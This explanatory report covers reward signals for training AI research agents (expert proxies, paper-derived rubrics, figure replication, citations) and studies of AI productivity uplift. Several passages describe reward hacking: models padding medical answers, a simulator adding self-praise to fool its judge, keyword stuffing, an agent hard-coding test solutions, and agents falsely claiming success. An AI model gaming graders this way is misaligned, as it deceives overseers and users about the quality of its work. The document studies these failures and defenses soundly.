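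The experts' comments also have to apply to work the experts have not seen. Haiku's improvement on 60 new proposals suggests they can, at least for similar proposals from the same programs. But the first-round story proxy stopped being a good enough guide as the model's writing changed, which is evidence against relying on this for long. The number of comments also matters. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance, though their models were much weaker than current ones, which can often judge work to some extent before seeing any expert comments.

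The wait for expert feedback seems manageable when the experts are grading short plans. Ye and Benton updated their fine-tuned proxies every 250 to 800 training steps, and reasonable changes to the interval made little difference. If human experts took two weeks over each batch, four rounds of comments would add about two months. But an expert who grades a plan is judging its promise, and the results of the research may take much longer to assess. One topic of Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, is that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Training can't be delayed that long, so it has to rely on early impressions.

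The hardest part is telling whether the model is learning to do research or to please the expert. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the stronger judge's scores rose at first along with the training judge's, which suggests that the model really improved early in training. But in one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two goals diverged widely. Model judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The researchers had used a strong judge during training, so the problem was probably the rubric, which can omit qualities such as factual precision and conciseness.

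Ye and Benton's results don't rule out the same problem, because the expert whose comments shaped the proxy also graded the final plans. Even the direct training that set their maximum could have taught Haiku to write plans that appeal to Opus without being better research. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In a stronger test of the loop, experts who had written none of the comments would grade the plans without knowing which model wrote them, and researchers would then carry out some of the experiments.

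## Can rubrics, replications and citations stand in for the expert?

Even Ye and Benton's most successful training loop needed thousands of expert comments. But published research already contains much expert judgment. Papers describe what their authors had to get right, their figures show what the experiments found, and their citations show which work other researchers used. Three research groups have turned these records into automatic rewards. Each reward improved the model trained on it, but none measures whether a new piece of research is correct or worth doing.

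### Extracting a rubric from a paper

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model, without expert feedback, to write research plans. One language model read published papers and extracted research goals, each with a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. Another model kept the best goal from each paper and cut its criteria to ten. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at leading conferences.

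One goal is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. Some of the criteria for this goal repeat requirements stated in it, such as working without manual help. Others appear only in the paper, such as comparing successive versions to decide when to stop revising. The model writing the plan sees the goal but not the criteria.

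The grader is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. It receives the criteria, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific and have no overlooked flaws. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of these guidelines. The reward is the share of criteria satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

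This grader is no more capable than the model it teaches, but its task is easier because it only has to recognize a stopping rule, while the planner has to produce one. Suppose the model includes a stopping rule in 20% of its plans and, as a grader, correctly judges whether a plan has one 90% of the time. Plans with the rule then earn credit for it 90% of the time and plans without it 10% of the time, so training favors the rule. Goel and colleagues compared eight plans per goal, and the chance that at least one of eight includes the rule is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. A model that never produced a stopping rule would learn nothing from the criterion. Goel and colleagues accordingly suggest that their training brings out abilities the model already has.

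In a smaller experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned from its own grading. The share of criteria it satisfied rose from 12.0% to 21.7%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. With a larger grader and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share reached 29.7%, but it was only 20.9% when the grader had no paper-specific criteria. When the model was instead trained to imitate the reference solutions, the share fell to 3.4%.

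### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then had 25 experts compare plans from the trained and untrained 30-billion-parameter models for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. A later version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok-4-Thinking for 59.6% of goals.

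The average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The trained model's plans won most comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements (77%), expected results (73%) and soundness (73%), but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because training had made the plans more complicated. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. This is close to the roughly 34 unanimous wins and three unanimous losses one would expect if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan for any goal.

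Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% for expected results is a forecast. The grader's scores also became unreliable after about 120 training steps, when they kept rising but began to diverge from Claude Sonnet 4's. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

The experts rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan, but the list could still leave out much of what a good plan needs.

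### Full marks for poor work

Suppose an agent has to find out whether removing duplicate reviews from a training set makes a small text classifier more accurate. A reasonable rubric might have five criteria:

1. The agent trains one model on the original data and another on the data without duplicates.
2. It trains a third model after removing the same number of reviews at random, to separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of having less data.
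3. It repeats each condition with at least three random seeds and reports the mean and the spread.
4. It reports accuracy on the dataset's standard test set.
5. It discusses at least one limitation.

The agent does all this and mentions that it tested only English reviews. It reports the results in the last column of this invented table and concludes that removing duplicates makes the classifier slightly worse.

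| Training data | 200 test reviews that also appear in the training data | 800 new test reviews | All 1,000 test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 85% | 87.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 88% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Random reviews removed | 97% | 84% | 86.6% |

The conclusion is wrong for new reviews, which are the ones that matter. Removing duplicates helps on those. A fifth of the test reviews also appear in the training data, and the models trained with duplicates have partly memorized them. The report still satisfies all five criteria, and every number in its results is correct. An expert might have asked whether the two sets overlap. Whoever wrote the rubric could add a criterion about overlap, but only after thinking of the problem.

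Rubrics used in training are mostly lists of things to include. In the medical rubrics studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%. It satisfied 49.6% of the criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content, down slightly from 51.6%. The answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy with a standard disclaimer.

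Adding up points makes the problem worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's medical answers to test how each change affected the reward. Naming one more concrete item, without analyzing it, raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on this reward learned to write answers four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

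### Praising one's own work

A model can also earn points for things it has not done. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a model that simulates terminals, websites and phones. During training, a model judge rated each of its predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy. The simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because they raised its scores. Repeating key terms from the judge's instructions also raised them.

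The Qwen team made three changes. It showed the judge only the prediction, leaving out the model's reasoning, where the model could also praise itself. It told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that added praise there would not raise the score. And it combined the judge's score with automatic correctness checks, weighted nine to one in favor of the judge. The checks alone could hardly have solved the problem. If both signals apply to the same prediction, each on a scale up to 25, failing the check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, while an empty assurance that adds three points to the judge's score raises the combined score by 2.7.

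Judges of ordinary answers show the same weakness. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, then used another model to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the point.

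Optimizing an agent's prompt can be enough to exploit a judge, without training the model's parameters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimizer learned which keywords the judge favored and had the agent put them into every explanation. The judge had matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Defenses and their results

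A stronger judge gives less false credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge in a medical experiment. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the points it newly awarded early in training, and 65% later on. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even a better judge cannot penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out.

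Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their full method also revises unclear criteria during training and tests whether another model can recover the key facts from the answer. On a set of medical research questions, models trained this way were 6 to 20 points more accurate than models trained with an ordinary judge, depending on the model. On a set of difficult health conversations, the gain was only about 3 points.

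*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. An answer that meets two of three equally weighted criteria therefore gets no points, whereas a simple sum would give it two thirds. Each group's credit is also cancelled if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The last column uses physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

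| Model | Score on the usual rubrics | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered part of the loss, but the trained model still scored well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Just shortening the answers recovered almost none of the loss.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues ignored a random selection of criteria at each training step, which raised a stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The method works less well when a rubric states the same requirement twice, because if each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. *RubricArmor*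 (2026) instead proposes repairing the rubric before training starts, which developers could combine with any of these methods.

### Learning by replicating figures

Graders of research plans see only a proposal, but when an agent replicates a published experiment, a judge can inspect the code and compare the result with a known one. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built a set of 310 such tasks called Replica. They took 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026 and removed one results figure at a time. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to produce the missing figure by running its own experiment. Many of the original experiments would take far longer, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

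Faraday is an agent built on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and trained on 242 machine-learning tasks. It decides what to investigate and can delegate the coding to OpenAI's Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claim rather than on details such as axis ranges. Faraday never saw the rubric. The judge, also Codex with GPT-5.5, saw the original figure, had ten minutes to examine the agent's files and transcript, and could rerun the code. It scored how closely the agent's figure resembled the original, how well the figure supported the paper's claim, how faithful the experiment was, how the agent used its computing time, and the agent's scientific integrity. During training, Falck and colleagues averaged three verdicts on each attempt. The judge also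 estimated how much each step had contributed, and training collapsed when they left out these estimates.

To validate the judge, Falck and colleagues had people with or working toward PhDs rank attempts at the same task from best to worst. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

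| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. The tasks were unusually contentious because Falck and colleagues had picked the ones on which this judge and a simpler one differed most. The judge was also much more consistent than it was accurate, when accuracy was measured against human judgments.

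The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. Faraday had trained on those tasks, so its 60% on 68 new tasks, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, is a fairer figure. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of tasks. Faraday is a small trained model that could use GPT-5.5, so the result means that it directed GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.5 directed itself.

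Unlike its rivals, Faraday had also learned in training what this judge rewards. Falck and colleagues partly addressed this by having Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback, which barely improved Codex's scores. People preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases where the judge had already given Faraday a large lead, so the study can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

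Individual cases suggest a real difference in method between Faraday and Claude. The experiment behind one paper's figure tests whether an agent playing Minecraft can apply skills it has learned to unfamiliar tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills in by hand, including those that solved the test tasks, so it did not test what the experiment was meant to test.

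### From replication to new questions

Faraday's success on papers from other sciences suggests that it learned more than how to repeat its training tasks. To test this further, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on published experiments, half with a different dataset and half with a different claim. The judge preferred Faraday's work to Codex's on 19 of them. But Falck and colleagues caution that nobody has compared the judge with people on such tasks.

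Even these variations came with a question and a paper describing a suitable method. Replication trains an agent to fill in missing details, fit an experiment to a budget and test the mechanism that matters. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations needed some of these skills, but they also failed to recognize when a result was too weak to publish or when to abandon an approach. A replication task requires much less of this judgment, because the original researchers have already found a working approach and a result worth reporting.

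### Learning from citations

Citations are a signal of which questions other researchers found worth pursuing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train a model called Scientific Judge. Raw counts would be misleading, since older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair having significantly more citations than the other. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited one.

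They tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for the version with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
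| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Conference review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. Training also helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so the trained model did not rely only on signs of a famous author or university. It seems to have learned something about what researchers value that holds across years and, to a lesser extent, across fields.

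A paper that researchers value is not always correct. Researchers cite papers to criticize them, to acknowledge a standard tool or because a topic is fashionable. Important work can also go unnoticed for years, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the model correctly favors a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible forecast of popularity, but it isn't evidence that either paper's experiments were sound. Since the model is given only titles and abstracts, it would score a fabricated study the same as an honest one with the same abstract.

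Tong and colleagues then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge as the reward model for training Scientific Thinker, which proposes follow-up ideas to recent papers. The judge compared each idea with the others proposed for the same paper, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the ideas of the trained 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker to those of the same model before this training 81.5% of the time. When the 4-billion-parameter judge had no citation training, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain did not depend on citations.

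No human experts rated these ideas, and nobody tested them in experiments. The panel may simply share Scientific Judge's preference for abstracts that sound important. Tong and colleagues propose carrying out some of the ideas, which would be a much better test but would again need experts to judge the results.

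## How well can developers and their models estimate the speed-up from AI?

A company can estimate how much AI has sped up its research by asking its staff. When Anthropic did this, its median researcher reported about four times as much output. Each answer depends on a guess about how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR knows of only one study that has compared such guesses with an experiment on the same people. Its participants were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

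### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, AI could not improve the result by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several, as it could if the trial had counted lines of code or completed changes.

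The trial measured the change in working time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Before the trial, the programmers expected S to be −24%. Afterwards, they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, which means that tasks took about a fifth longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast −39% and −38%.

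The slowdown was measured from times the programmers recorded themselves. They could report how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers knew their code unusually well, their projects had strict quality standards, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues thought that later models might speed up the same people. The gap of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement matters more for judging self-reports, although 16 people are too few to show how large the gap usually is. A review of research on coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), also found strong evidence of gains in studies of perceived productivity, but many more neutral and negative results from objective measures.

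### Why the trial is hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts each result into a speed-up, 1/(1 + S), where a figure below 1 means a slowdown.

| Group | Change in time (S) | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
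| Second trial, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

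Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a 38% reduction. If the programmer withholds the four tasks with 80% savings, the trial will measure a reduction of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers choosier. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, but it can't say by how much.

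METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids these refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold tasks that were best suited to AI. But the 1.8 compares one model with another, and it can't be converted into a speed-up over working without AI.

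### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire.

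Gains in speed and value differ because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. In an example from the survey report, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic worked 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as fast that week, but the website may add little to their research.

A separate note by METR (2026) works this out for a programmer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the programmer's daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to measure the gain:

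- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 8/6 ≈ 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 12/8 = 1.5.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, or 1.41 times.

The gain in value lies between the two speed-ups, and METR explains that this holds in general when people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. The gap between the two speed-ups widens as AI improves. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the speed-up is 1.67 on the old work and 3 on the new work, and the gain in value is 2.24. People asked how much AI speeds them up probably think of the work they do now, which gives the highest answer.

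METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. It examined the seven respondents who answered at least two of the value questions with 10 or more. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that did not match METR's impression of current agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

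METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the bias found in the first trial, or overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people whose output is being assessed.

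### What eight times as much code implies

Company records are an alternative to these guesses, but they can overstate the speed-up. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

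Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues that the figure implies *researcher uplift* of more than two, meaning that AI is worth as much as having every researcher work more than twice as fast at everything. The argument has five premises:

1. A line of code merged now is worth as much as one merged before AI.
2. Before AI, researchers spent half their time coding.
3. AI does not speed up the other half of their work. This is deliberately pessimistic.
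4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
5. Research output depends on code and other work according to a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal shares, output is the square root of code times other work.

If half of work time is spent coding, and code increases eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.83. In general, output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which code increases and β is the share of time spent coding.

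The fifth premise looks arbitrary, so Kwa replaces it with a broader family of formulas. A parameter σ expresses how easily code can substitute for other work, and σ = 1 gives the original formula. The table shows what an eightfold increase in code would imply for different values of σ.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
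| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time away from coding. Merging eight times as much code then requires coding to have become extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the increase.

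The other premises matter more. If coding took up only a third of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is 8^(1/3) = 2, and a smaller share gives less. Kwa chose one half because that was about the median answer among people Kwa had asked. AI may also help most with unimportant code. When Kwa assumes this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The first premise is the weakest. In the 2025 trial, ten of the programmers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the real increase in merged code per person is not eightfold but 8/1.83 ≈ 4.4, and √4.4 ≈ 2.1. Combining this with the assumption about unimportant code gives 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because most of the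 increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Merged code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026.

Researchers may also merge code that works but hardly matters, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. The fourth premise limits how much of this code they would write, but people also use coding agents for convenience or fun. Nate Rush, one of the METR researchers who disagree with Kwa, suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and √2.5 ≈ 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but does not think a single measure can establish it.

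After these discounts, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. By the square-root formula, that would require about 6.25 times as much useful code, and even an uplift of 2 would require four times as much. Only Anthropic has the code needed to measure the real increase. The estimate could also be too low, because AI probably helps with work other than coding. If AI made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the original figure of 2.83 would rise to about 3.2.

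Researcher uplift does not speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress speeds up by the researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. A researcher uplift above two is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. METR has since assessed this question with access to internal evidence.

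### When the other half cannot shrink

Kwa's main formula allows extra code to make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose instead that each experiment needs one day of coding and one day of planning and interpretation, and that no amount of extra code can replace the second day. If coding becomes s times as fast, each experiment takes 1 + 1/s days instead of two, so output rises by a factor of

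2 / (1 + 1/s).

| Speed-up in coding (s) | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× |
| 4× | 1.60× |
| 8× | 1.78× |
| Coding takes no time | 2.00× |

Output can at most double, because the second day remains. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Under these conditions, twice as many experiments require only twice as much code, so researchers would not need eight times as much. Kwa therefore rejects strictly fixed proportions as incompatible with Anthropic's figure. But this again assumes that researchers need the extra code. If everything beyond the first doubling is padding or unimportant tools, Anthropic could merge eight times as much code and still be limited by the other half of the work.

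The limit changes if AI affects the rest of the work. If AI shortens planning and interpretation by a quarter, the limit rises to 2/0.75 ≈ 2.7. If checking the AI's code adds a fifth of a day to each experiment, it falls to 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff merged more code.

The share of time spent coding must also come from the period before AI. In an example from METR (2026), a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, this work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so the total speed-up is 20/8 = 2.5. Coding is 80% of the work without AI, so the limit on the speed-up is 1/0.2 = 5. Using the 50% share from the day with AI would wrongly give a limit of 2. For someone who spent half the day coding before AI, the same tool would speed up the old tasks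 by a factor of only 1.6.

### Asking a model instead

A model can estimate how long work would have taken without AI for far more tasks than people have the patience to assess. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. It estimated how many hours a competent professional with the necessary skills and background would need for the same tasks. Separately, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time for reading, thinking and reviewing. On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI and that AI had cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold speed-up.

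Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. When it reworded the prompt, Claude's answers stayed very similar, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is right. The second test compared estimates with the actual times programmers had recorded for 1,000 software tasks. It used rank correlation, which measures how well the estimates order tasks by length, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and the programmers' own estimates scored 0.50, although Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. On a measure that also reflects the size of the differences between tasks, the programmers did clearly better, with 0.67 against 0.46. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

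Neither test covered the time people spend with AI, which is the other half of the calculation. The conversation doesn't show how long the user spent checking the answer elsewhere, correcting it or starting again in a new session, so Claude has to guess. If a task would take 84 minutes without AI and takes 17 minutes in the chat, the saving is 80% and the speed-up is about 5. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking the result, the saving falls to 56% and the speed-up to about 2.3. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures may be too high for this reason, and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings.

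Surveys can miss the same extra work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at work, 18% of responses mentioned the effort of verifying output, and some said it could outweigh the time saved. The survey's question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so it left out time spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI.

### Estimates from coding transcripts

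Coding agents leave a fuller record than chats do. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-4o summarized the agent's actions but kept the code changes, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed or abandoned tasks and any work needed only because of the agent, such as configuring it. METR estimated the time staff had spent by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

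The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's real gains. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging more than two main agents at a time. Parallel work could be a real advantage that the 2025 trial missed, but it could also encourage people to give agents less important tasks.

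METR checked the model's estimates against 34 estimates by staff, most of them for their own transcripts. The two usually differed by no more than a factor of two to three, and their correlation was 0.83. Claude's correlation in Anthropic's test was lower, at 0.46, but that test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times. METR's comparison with human estimates would not reveal a bias that people and models share.

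The model usually estimated longer times than the staff did, partly because it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. An agent's false claim of success could therefore add to the estimated speed-up until somebody noticed the error, and the correction might appear only in a later transcript that the model judged separately. The count of ten-minute periods also omits time the user spends without typing a message, such as half an hour reading the agent's code.

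Even perfect time estimates would not show whether the work was worth doing. One staff member labeled eight pull requests and would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. If it was worth nothing, a measured speed-up of 10x would fall to 5.3x.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to public code from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change, and Epoch used the middle estimate. The share of the contributors' working days that contained more than 24 hours' worth of this work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so these days seem to be clear evidence of a speed-up.

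The threshold depends on uncertain estimates, however. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, but for the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are 2.5 times too high, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains only 9.6. A constant error would matter less for the rise from 2% to 8%, because it would affect both years. But the rise could also reflect longer code or less important changes. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

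Models can thus sort tasks by length about as well as programmers can, and they can apply the same standard to thousands of records. They have not been shown to be better than people at estimating the total benefit of AI. METR suggests comparing transcript estimates with the results of a randomized trial, but that would require programmers still willing to do some work without AI.

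## Can outsiders check what a developer says about its progress?

Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole company is even harder than measuring how much it speeds up one programmer, because nobody can run a second Anthropic without AI for comparison. An outsider can instead ask whether the company's models are improving faster than before, and whether AI is the reason. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to answer this. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion is narrower, covering only well-specified tasks and comparing the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It rests mostly on evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.

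### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR internal training metrics and forecasts for a future model.

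Some of the benchmark scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out the value of knowing the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

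METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could affect its own future access to companies by criticizing a company's redactions.

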